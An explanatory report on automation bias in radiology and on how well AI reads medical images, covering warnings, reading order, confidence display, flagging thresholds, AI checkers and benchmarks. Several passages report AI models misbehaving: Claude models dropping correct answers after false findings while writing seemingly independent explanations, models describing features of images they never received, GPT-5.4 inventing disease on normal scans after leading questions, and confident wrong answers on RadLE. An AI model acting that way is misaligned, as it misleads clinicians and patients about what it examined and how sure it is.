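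Radiologists have an advantage at the last two steps because they have the scan in front of them and know how to read it. They are likely to do worse at the earlier steps. They already know that software makes mistakes, so a general notice gives them no new information, and they would see it dozens of times a day while working through a long list of scans. A reminder to check the image would also come too late for a reader who has already looked at a tumour and dismissed it, as some of the British screening readers may have done.

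A useful trial would run for months and randomly assign radiologists to see a general warning, a specific one or none. A specific warning might be that the tool often fails on scans in which the patient moved. The researchers would need to measure how many of the AI's errors each group caught and how many of its correct answers each group rejected. If errors were as rare as in normal practice, the trial would need a very large number of scans, so the researchers might have to add known difficult cases to the ordinary workload.

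### The case for keeping warnings

Warnings are still worth keeping. They cost providers almost nothing, they are true, and none of these experiments found that a plain warning made people significantly more likely to accept a wrong answer. The second Deusto experiment, the study using logic questions and, less certainly, the Toronto classroom study all suggest some benefit. Even if a warning helped only one person in a hundred catch an error, it would help 100 of every 10,000 people who received a wrong answer.

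Warnings probably help newcomers most. Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest using them for people who are new to a system or consult it only occasionally, because they have had less time to get used to the message and may not know what kinds of mistakes to expect. Sharma and colleagues fear that if a company removed its warnings, people might conclude that the mistakes had stopped.

The evidence gives companies some reason to reword their warnings. "I'm not sure" worked better than "It's not clear", and describing where a system fails looks more promising than stating that it can fail. A warning to lawyers could say that the chatbot sometimes invents court decisions and that asking it whether a case is real does not verify it. This would add one line to the screen and cover both mistakes that Steven Schwartz made.

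The main danger is that companies and hospitals treat a warning as proof that somebody is checking the AI's output, an assumption Blanchard and colleagues caution against. They also point out that organisations that post a disclaimer often advertise the same system as reliable. A patient who has just read that a hospital's chatbot gives trusted answers has a reason to ignore the disclaimer underneath.

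## Ways to get AI output checked besides warnings

Besides warning radiologists that its AI makes mistakes, a hospital can hide the AI's answer until they have read the scan, show how certain each answer is, or change how readily the AI flags possible problems. It can also train radiologists on known errors, or have a second AI check the first one's work. Nearly all of these methods take extra time, cause false alarms or lose some of the AI's good advice.

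### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). With AI, the usual form is to have users record their own answer before they see the AI's. Milder forms make them wait for the AI's answer or click a button to see it. All of these are ways to influence whether users check the AI's answer. A radiologist who records a reading first has to look at the scan, though she can still abandon a correct reading after seeing the AI's answer.

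*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) discusses an online experiment that tested all three forms. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate, with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer and explanation immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those given a forcing step. People without AI were right 49% of the time, so forcing prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy. Forcing also made people follow the AI less when it was right, and overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%).

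Forcing sometimes doesn't work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Users also tend to find the most effective forms the most frustrating. A radiologist in a hurry could record "normal" for every scan just to unlock the AI's answer.

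People who read an image carefully before seeing the AI's results may then rely too much on their own judgment. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's results with each image. The other recorded its own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's results.

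| | AI shown at once | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a critical finding they saw but the AI had not flagged | 22% | 9% |
| Average time per image | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |

The accuracy figures cover only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree. Taken at face value, reading first raised accuracy by 4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6%.

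Those accuracy differences are small enough to be chance, but the radiologists who read first rarely changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they probably rejected a lot of good advice. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague when they disagreed with the AI.

The researchers were surprised that reading first did not add time. But participants' average times ranged from just over a minute per image to more than six, so a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

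Screening programmes can use this order on a large scale. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how radiologists in MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast screening, read each mammogram first without the software's marks and then with them. AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for ordinary double reading, and cut the reading workload by almost half. The AI also decided which scans needed two readers, so the trial can't show how much the order of reading contributed.

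### Doctor first or AI first

Seeing a doctor's answer first can bias a language model, just as seeing the AI's answer first can bias a doctor. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, assigned 70 American physicians to one of two ways of working with a customised GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps for a written case before answering. The other group answered using ordinary references, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and could then revise their answers. The AI could also compare the two opinions and criticise each diagnosis.

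In one trial, physicians who saw the AI's assessment before making their own scored 85%, while those who assessed the case first scored 82%. The latter group had scored 75% before consulting the AI, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the groups could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

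The higher scores of physicians who saw the AI's answer first don't show that they checked it better. The AI outscored unaided physicians, so deferring to it more would also have raised their scores. The researchers planted no errors in GPT-4's advice, so the trial is better evidence of the advice's value than of physicians' resistance to bad advice. When physicians answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

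Answering first took longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631, but the difference could be due to chance. Excluding the six participants who had not followed the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant.

A less obvious problem was that the physician's diagnoses biased the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had seen them and 3% when it had not, even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently first. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little and may make a doctor more confident in a mistake. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which tested eight models, also treats the doctor's stated reasoning as something that can improve or worsen the AI's advice. Hospitals could avoid the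 problem by running the AI on the case before the doctor types anything and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the earlier trial, in which access to GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores. That may be right, but their participants were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

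### Showing how sure the AI is

Showing the AI's certainty for each answer works like the selective warning described earlier, because it points readers to the answers that most need checking. Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment with wrong BI-RADS ratings, suggested showing the probability of each output as a safeguard, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, but his experiment did not test this.

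At the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) meeting in December 2026, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented a framework that sorts AI results on mammograms into three zones. Results classed as reliable go into a "rule-in" zone if positive and a "rule-out" zone if negative. For the rest, the researchers advise radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

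Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these results:

| | Unaided reading | Standard AI | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% (93% in the article's summary) |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly. The comparison with unaided reading suggests radiologists used the framework, so this was probably a small reader study rather than a test of the algorithm alone. Hall does not give the number of readers or cases, and Bahl said larger reader studies are needed.

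The negative predictive values would be very different in a clinic. A third of the cases that unaided readers cleared were cancer, so a very large share of the images must have shown cancer. In ordinary screening, well over 99% of clearances are right even without AI, so the 28-point gain would shrink to a fraction of a point. The gain in sensitivity could matter much more, if it holds up.

These averages also don't show what happens when the framework marks a wrong AI result as reliable. If a cancer falls in the rule-out zone, readers are told that the AI is reliable on that case, so they may be even less likely to find the cancer than if ordinary software had left it unmarked. A hospital would need to know how many cancers fall in that zone and how many of them readers still catch.

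Radiologists may also respond badly to AI output that expresses uncertainty. According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays in which AI assistance did not improve average accuracy. The radiologists generally gave the AI's output too little weight. AI assistance helped most when its predictions were confident and the radiologists were not, while uncertain predictions made the radiologists perform worse. Rajpurkar proposes showing AI assistance only when the clinician is unsure. This would avoid some bad advice but would not help a radiologist who is confident and wrong.

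### Explanations, heat maps and sources

An explanation can help people recognise an error if checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to and was wrong one time in five. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

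The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance on 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. On 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. A maze that size takes a lot of effort to solve, but it is easy to check whether a highlighted path crosses a wall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones earned them more money, which suggests they weighed the effort of checking against its benefits.

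Medical images rarely offer such an easy check. A heat map can show a radiologist which spot led the AI to flag an image, but not whether that spot is cancer, and it may not point to a cancer that the AI missed. Heat maps are therefore least useful for the kind of error that AI most consistently makes radiologists miss.

An explanation that people don't check can still persuade them. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research suggesting that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust and anchors people to the AI's answer. Sources that seem to support a wrong answer can also persuade people, as in the dermatology experiment described earlier.

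Developers can make explanations easier to check. The Microsoft review by Passi and colleagues reports that explanations designed for verification reduce overreliance, as do an AI's critiques of its own answers. A chatbot could show the exact sentence of a guideline beside the claim it supports, instead of a link to the whole document. Report-drafting software could link each finding to its location on the scan. A radiologist could then spot an invented nodule in seconds, but the links would not help find a nodule that the draft left out.

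### Moving the threshold

A manufacturer or hospital can also change which errors the AI makes by lowering its threshold for flagging a case. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the AI flags 48 of 60 cancers and 497 healthy women. If a lower threshold raised its sensitivity from 80% to 95% and reduced its specificity from 95% to 85%, it would flag 57 cancers and 1,491 healthy women.

Readers would have 1,003 more flags to check, and those flags would include nine more cancers. At a minute per flag, that is just under two hours of work per extra cancer, compared with about 13 hours for rechecking everything the AI had originally cleared. The flags also show the reader where to look. By these invented but plausible figures, lowering the threshold would find missed cancers with much less work than asking radiologists to be more vigilant.

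The AI would also raise 994 more false alarms. Only one flag in 27 would be a cancer, down from one in 11, and readers who dismiss many false flags may start dismissing real cancers too. More cautious readers may instead recall hundreds of healthy women. Readers could also be more likely to miss the three cancers that the AI still misses if they trust a sensitive tool to find everything, as some did in the aneurysm study.

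The threshold for flagging a finding matters even when readers can see the AI's score. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, a red triangle appeared beside any finding to which the AI gave at least 60% confidence. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of findings scored from 55% to 59%, but 48% of those scored from 60% to 65%. The scores were nearly the same, so the triangle probably caused most of the jump. The rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%, among radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's results.

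*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested AI as a replacement for the first of two readers. At the chosen threshold, the AI matched human sensitivity but had lower specificity, and final accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a human read first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI rather than a human colleague. However, second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

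More disagreement also means more arbitration, where further readers settle a case. In one trial that the same paper cites, replacing the second radiologist with AI halved the number of independent human readings but increased arbitration by 38%. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, suggests matching the AI's threshold to the readers. A sensitive AI may suit readers who rarely call an image abnormal, while a more specific one may be better if false alarms are the main worry.

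### Practice on the AI's mistakes

Conti and colleagues recommend targeted training to help radiologists use AI without deferring to it. General instruction may not be enough, since it did not prevent overreliance in the Pakistani trial. Practising on scans that a particular tool got wrong should be more useful, because radiologists could learn what kinds of mistakes it makes, such as missing a tumour in dense breast tissue.

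Radiologists also need to find out about their own mistakes. A screening programme could match cancers that appear between rounds with the earlier mammograms, then show each radiologist what she and the AI both missed. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants feedback during practice but not during the main task, partly because people react strongly to seeing an algorithm fail. That reaction could be useful in a hospital, though after seeing a bad miss a radiologist might distrust the tool's correct answers for a while.

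Waiting for real misses is slow, so a hospital could add test cases to the normal worklist, using old scans with confirmed cancers that the AI had failed to flag. In the screening example, one in every 788 scans the AI clears contains a cancer. Adding 50 test cases to the 10,000 mammograms would raise that to about one in 153, giving readers more reason to keep looking.

The test cases would also show whether readers are checking the AI's output. If a reader found 25 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate would run from roughly 36% to 64%. Fifty cases are therefore too few to rank colleagues fairly, but enough to identify a reader who had almost stopped checking. Reading the extra scans would take less than an hour at a minute each. The hospital would have to make sure that nobody acted on a test result as if it belonged to a current patient.

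None of the experiments above tested the use of test cases with quick feedback, so the effect on radiologists is uncertain. Dratsch also suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, and such test cases would be one way to do that. Participants in the maze experiment checked more when accuracy paid better, which is some indirect support for this approach.

### Can a second AI do the checking?

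A second AI can check every scan without fatigue, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a second system, also with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, rereads the 9,455 mammograms that the first one cleared. If their errors are unrelated, it will flag about 10 of the 12 missed cancers and wrongly flag 472 healthy women. If half of those 12 cancers are undetectable to both systems, it will find only about five. Systems trained on similar images are likely to miss some of the same cancers.

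A checker that sees the first answer may also defer to it, as people do. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a false finding, presented either as the output of an image-analysis tool or as a radiologist's written statement. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

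| Model | False finding from a tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Opus 5 resisted the false tool findings mostly by ignoring the tool. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool, and so did not receive the false finding, in seven of its 15 cases.

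It is unclear whether the models deferred because of the radiologist label itself, since the radiologist's statement appeared in the conversation automatically, whereas a model had to request the tool's output. The experiment was also a small pilot that covered far fewer than its planned 251 cases. Still, an AI that gives up correct answers this easily would be a poor check on a radiologist's draft if it saw the draft first.

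The models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Opus 5 first wrote that an X-ray showed no flattening of the diaphragm to suggest over-inflated lungs. After reading the false statement, it described over-inflated lungs and said that this agreed with the radiologist. To someone reviewing only the second answer, it would have looked like an independent reading. Telling the models to check the tool's findings against the image lowered the error rate in three of the four, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

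Research on computer code suggests that AI checkers share another weakness with radiologists. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models notes from an analysis program and had them look for security flaws in code. False assurances that the code contained a safety check lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms about a missing check never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. Telling models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having them verify each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points, but a second model's smaller gain could have been due to chance.

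Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, compared an AI checker with fixed rules. Six AI agents (language models that can look up and write to records) handled simulated radiology paperwork, such as follow-up lists and summaries for cancer meetings. Some records contained a misleading statement, such as an outside letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The rules checked facts such as whether a cited report existed and belonged to the right examination. The AI checker then looked for contradictions and unsupported certainty.

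| Safeguard | Attempts with at least one serious error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and AI checker | 13.2% |

Together, the two safeguards prevented about a third of the serious errors. The reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance, but adding the AI checker produced a further significant drop. When the records contained misleading information, 17.4% of attempts ended in a serious error even with both safeguards on. In a test with two of the agents, a larger model did no better as the checker, possibly because the records seemed to support the remaining errors well.

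About two thirds of the actions the safeguards blocked were correct. Blocking them did little harm in the simulation, because the agents could revise their work and try again. In a hospital, a person might have to review each blocked action.

The experiment used only text, so it doesn't show whether an AI checker can find a tumour that another AI has missed. It is better evidence that an AI checker can catch clerical errors, such as a report that names the wrong side of the body. Eminovic and colleagues recommend that people concentrate on the statements that automated safeguards can't verify. In radiology, these include the judgement that a scan is normal, which takes the most work to check.

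## How well AI reads images without a specialist

If an AI system read scans well enough alone, hospitals would not need to worry about whether radiologists checked its output. Most of the evidence on whether AI can do this is indirect. The largest trial of AI in breast screening had a radiologist read every scan, and most tests of AI working alone use old scans or exam-style questions. Systems trained on hospital scans perform very differently from general chatbots, and test scores can go out of date within months.

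### The Swedish screening trial

In MASAI, the trial in which radiologists read each mammogram before seeing the software's marks, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to one of two groups. In the first, two radiologists read every mammogram, the usual practice in Sweden. In the second, an AI system scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so a human still read every image.

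AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and no increase in false positives. The rates given earlier, 6.1 and 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, imply a smaller gain because they come from an interim analysis.

Screening also finds slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not automatically better. The researchers therefore followed the women to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The readers missed some of these, and others grew too late to be seen at screening. The interval cancer rates and sensitivities below come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), and the detection rates are calculated from those figures.

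| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | about 6.4 | about 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial did not show that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline says that AI cut them by 12%. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it did. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) also reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group, but that comparison rests on even fewer cases.

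The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Finding a harmless cancer at screening raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one.

This method can save at most half of a programme's readings, because one radiologist still reads each scan. In the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, it would save none. The trial also doesn't show how well the AI would have done alone, because a cancer that the AI gave a score of 3 but the radiologist found still counted as a success for the AI-supported group.

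### Letting AI clear mammograms alone

To save more, a programme has to let the AI read some mammograms alone. Under the Norwegian proposal described earlier, it would do so for about 70% of examinations and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. At the detection rate of MASAI's standard group, screening 10,000 women would find about 50 cancers. The AI would clear about 7,000 of those women and miss one or two of the cancers.

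The programme could make up for those missed cancers by finding others. About 18 of the same 10,000 women would develop an interval cancer even though two radiologists had read their mammograms. If the AI rated some of those mammograms as high-risk, and radiologists then found two of the cancers, the programme would find slightly more cancers than before. Yao and Chae report that the Norwegian system had an AUC of 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers combined, so it may well flag some of the interval cancers.

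Old data can't show whether radiologists would act on those flags. Radiologists might also be more alert with the low-risk scans gone, because cancer would be about three times as common among the scans they read.

A trial could settle the matter, but it would have to be very large. If every cancer the AI wrongly cleared was diagnosed before the next screening round, and radiologists offset none of these misses, interval cancers would rise from 1.76 to about 1.9 per 1,000, an 8% increase. MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, could not rule out an 18% rise. Ruling out even a 10% rise would take about a million women if the two methods were equally good.

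In a cheaper design, radiologists could keep reading every scan while researchers recorded which ones the AI would have cleared and counted the cancers among them. This would measure how many cancers the AI would miss in current practice, but not how radiologists behave once they see only the scans the AI has passed to them.

### Models trained on hospital scans

Older medical AI usually looked for one disease. Newer specialised models learn from whole scans paired with radiologists' reports, so nobody has to mark each abnormality by hand, and one model can cover many diseases.

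In September 2026, *Science* published a paper on *RADAR*, an AI model that Alibaba's DAMO Academy developed with a Zhejiang University hospital. The model was trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations to identify 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures. On nearly 40,000 examinations from routine care, its average AUC was 0.913, according to the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026)).

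The developers also compared RADAR with 26 radiologists, 11 senior and 15 junior, on scans from 300 patients. Its average performance was better than 23 of the radiologists', and the three who did slightly better were senior. With RADAR's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%.

This is some of the best evidence that a specialised model can match experts on a broad task. But with 300 patients and 146 findings, many findings may have appeared in only a few patients, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy on any one disease. The test also seems to have left out the symptoms, history and blood results that radiologists normally use.

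A model that checks for many diseases can produce several false positives per patient, which is a problem if nobody reviews its output. If a model checks for 146 findings with a specificity of 95% for each, a healthy person would get about seven false positives on average. Reducing that to one would require an average specificity of 99.3%. A radiologist can dismiss most false positives at a glance, but a model working alone would need much stricter thresholds, which would make it miss more disease.

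NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* reports that Merlin, a similar CT model from Stanford, matched or exceeded specialist models on every task tested. Merlin's developers hope to win regulatory approval for simpler tasks first and still want to improve its report writing.

#### Neuro-VL

In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe Neuro-VL, a brain-scan model released in November 2026. They trained it at the University of Michigan on more than 900,000 CT and MRI studies and attached it to a small general language model so users can ask it questions. They tested it on later scans from the same hospital system and on 24 public collections from 21 countries.

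Zhao and colleagues grouped nearly 32,000 questions into 17 combinations of task and data source. Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, on 16 of them, and its average lead across all 17 was 15.9 percentage points. The gap was larger for children's scans, where Neuro-VL scored 89.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 61.8%. The comparison does not include the newer models OpenAI had released by November.

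Some of Neuro-VL's margin may come from training on similar questions, because the researchers used GPT-5 models to turn radiologists' reports into its training questions and wrote many of the test questions the same way. More importantly, they did not have radiologists answer the test questions. The answer key for many of these questions was the radiologist's report, so a model that correctly reported something the radiologist had missed would have lost marks. The study shows that Neuro-VL reads brain scans better than the general models it was compared with, but not how it compares with a specialist.

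The study also tested whether a misleading question could change the models' answers. The test used 320 scans reported as normal and 246 scans showing either a glioma (a brain tumour) or an infarct (tissue that has died for lack of blood). The table shows how often each model gave an acceptable answer.

| Scan and question | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral question | 96.1% | 87.7% |
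| Normal scan, question assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal scan, question assumes a disease in a particular place | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Glioma or infarct, question gives the right diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Glioma or infarct, question gives a wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |
| Glioma or infarct, question gives a wrong location | 91.5% | 57.7% |

A model that always agreed with the diagnosis suggested in the question would score 100% when the suggestion was right and 0% when it was wrong. GPT-5.4 was about halfway between that and a model that ignores the suggestion. Worried people ask leading questions, so a patient who uploads a normal scan and asks where the tumour is could get a detailed description of one. In one of the study's examples, GPT-5.4 described an apparent collection of pus on a normal MRI after reading that the patient had a fever.

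Neuro-VL's resistance to false assumptions came from its training. Early versions agreed with them, so Zhao and colleagues added examples in which the right response was to correct the question. Developers of general models could presumably do the same.

Neuro-VL still has weaknesses that would matter if it were used without a specialist. Its estimates of tumour size were off by an average of 7 to 9 mm in each dimension, too much to tell reliably whether a 30 mm tumour had grown to 35 mm. It writes out its reasoning, but the researchers caution that this may not be how it reached its answer. All the tests used stored scans, and a study of clinicians working with the model is under way.

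#### Why general models lack this training

*Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) explains that hospitals generally can't publish CT and MRI scans of the head because someone could reconstruct the patient's face from them. General models learn mostly from public data, so their training data includes few complete scans. *Pillar-0* (Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing medical models also tended to treat a three-dimensional scan as a series of low-quality flat pictures and to discard fine differences in grey that radiologists rely on.

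However, models labelled as medical do not necessarily read images better. Neuro-VL beat several smaller medical models by a wider margin than it beat GPT-5.4. Training on very large numbers of complete scans of the kind the model will read seems to help.

### General chatbots on hard cases

The best-known test of general models on medical images is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. It uses 50 difficult cases that radiologists submitted: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Each has a single clear diagnosis that an expert could reach from the image alone. Readers scored one point for an exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one. The lab keeps the cases private, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

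*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compares AI models with four radiologists and four trainees on the same test. The researchers tested five models through their public websites in August 2025 and added Gemini 3 Pro that November.

| Reader | Date of model test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, developer interface | November 2025 | 57% |
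| Gemini 3 Pro, website | November 2025 | 51% |
| Trainees | | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

The best score rose by more than 20 points in three months. One case that Gemini 3 Pro solved was appendicitis. GPT-5 had failed to locate the appendix and wavered between other bowel diseases. Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix, described it as widened and filled with fluid, and ruled out several similar-looking conditions.

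The claim that Gemini 3 Pro overtook the trainees is less secure. The original paper puts the trainees at 45% overall but at 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and three scores above 50% can't average 45%. Weighted by case numbers, they average 56%. If that is the true figure, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than the trainees when used through the website and about the same when used through the developer interface. The radiologists were clearly ahead on either figure.

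#### Scoring confidence as well as accuracy

Readers in the first version of RadLE were told to give one diagnosis and express no uncertainty. Version 2, released in July 2026, has 200 cases, and readers rate their confidence from 0 to 4 with each answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses as many if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

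The maximum is 2,000 points, or ten per case. Suppose two readers each get 120 of the 200 cases right. One is fully confident every time and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The other admits not knowing on 40 of the 80 cases they would have got wrong and scores 1,200 − 400 = 800. On this scale, answering with full confidence instead of admitting not knowing raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

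Human experts scored 988.7, less than half of the available points. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of the 16 models, at 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with raw accuracy close to the experts', but it scored no higher than 758, at least 230 points below them. Most of that gap probably comes from confident mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro would have gained ten points each time it answered "I don't know" instead of making one, so it would have had to do this in at least 24 cases to catch up.

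This is a failure of calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. It limits how a hospital can use an otherwise accurate model. If confidence tracked accuracy, the hospital could let the model report high-confidence cases and send the rest to a radiologist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate index of this ability. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models built for medicine did poorly. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

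The July ranking predates GPT-6 Astra and later versions of Claude Fable. Scores on version 1 rose quickly, so the ranking may already understate what the best models can do.

### Right answers without the image

A model can score well on a medical image test without being able to read the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, with and without the pictures. GPT-5 got most of its score from the written description of the patient. Without the pictures, its score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*.

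The researchers then picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the picture and 37.7% without it, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Some of the questions may have been in its training data, since many are public, or it may have learned which answers tend to be correct. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones, GPT-5's score without the picture fell to 20%, which suggests it had been relying on the familiar set of options.

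Guessing is a sensible response to a multiple-choice test, and the instructions told the models to reply only with an option. GPT-4o often refused to answer without the picture and got the lowest score, 3.4%, although refusing is the best response when a patient's image has failed to upload.

More worryingly, when the researchers asked models for reasons, the models sometimes described visual features of an image they had never received. A reader could not have told from such an explanation that the image was missing, so a patient or a hurried doctor might take the detail as proof that the model had examined the scan.

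In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 40 questions so that one of the wrong options became right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this as a sign that models match familiar pictures to familiar answers, but acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder. A model that ignored the picture would have scored much lower than 51.7%, so GPT-5 was using it at least some of the time.

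These results describe models from 2025. They are a reason to distrust scores on public question sets, including recent ones, unless the testers also report how well the model does without the image.

### A ten-year-old network against frontier models

A small test from October 2026 suggests that general models still lag on some kinds of image. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on two photographs of each of 200 skin lesions, one taken through a dermatologist's magnifying lens. Half the lesions were cancerous or precancerous and half were harmless, and a biopsy had settled each diagnosis. The models chose from six diagnoses.

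For comparison, Lynch, a dermatologist, took an image-recognition network that Google published in 2015 and retrained it for about 20 minutes on 68,011 skin images.

| | Retrained network | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions | 125 of 200 (62%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 85 of 200 (42%) |
| Melanomas | 13 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
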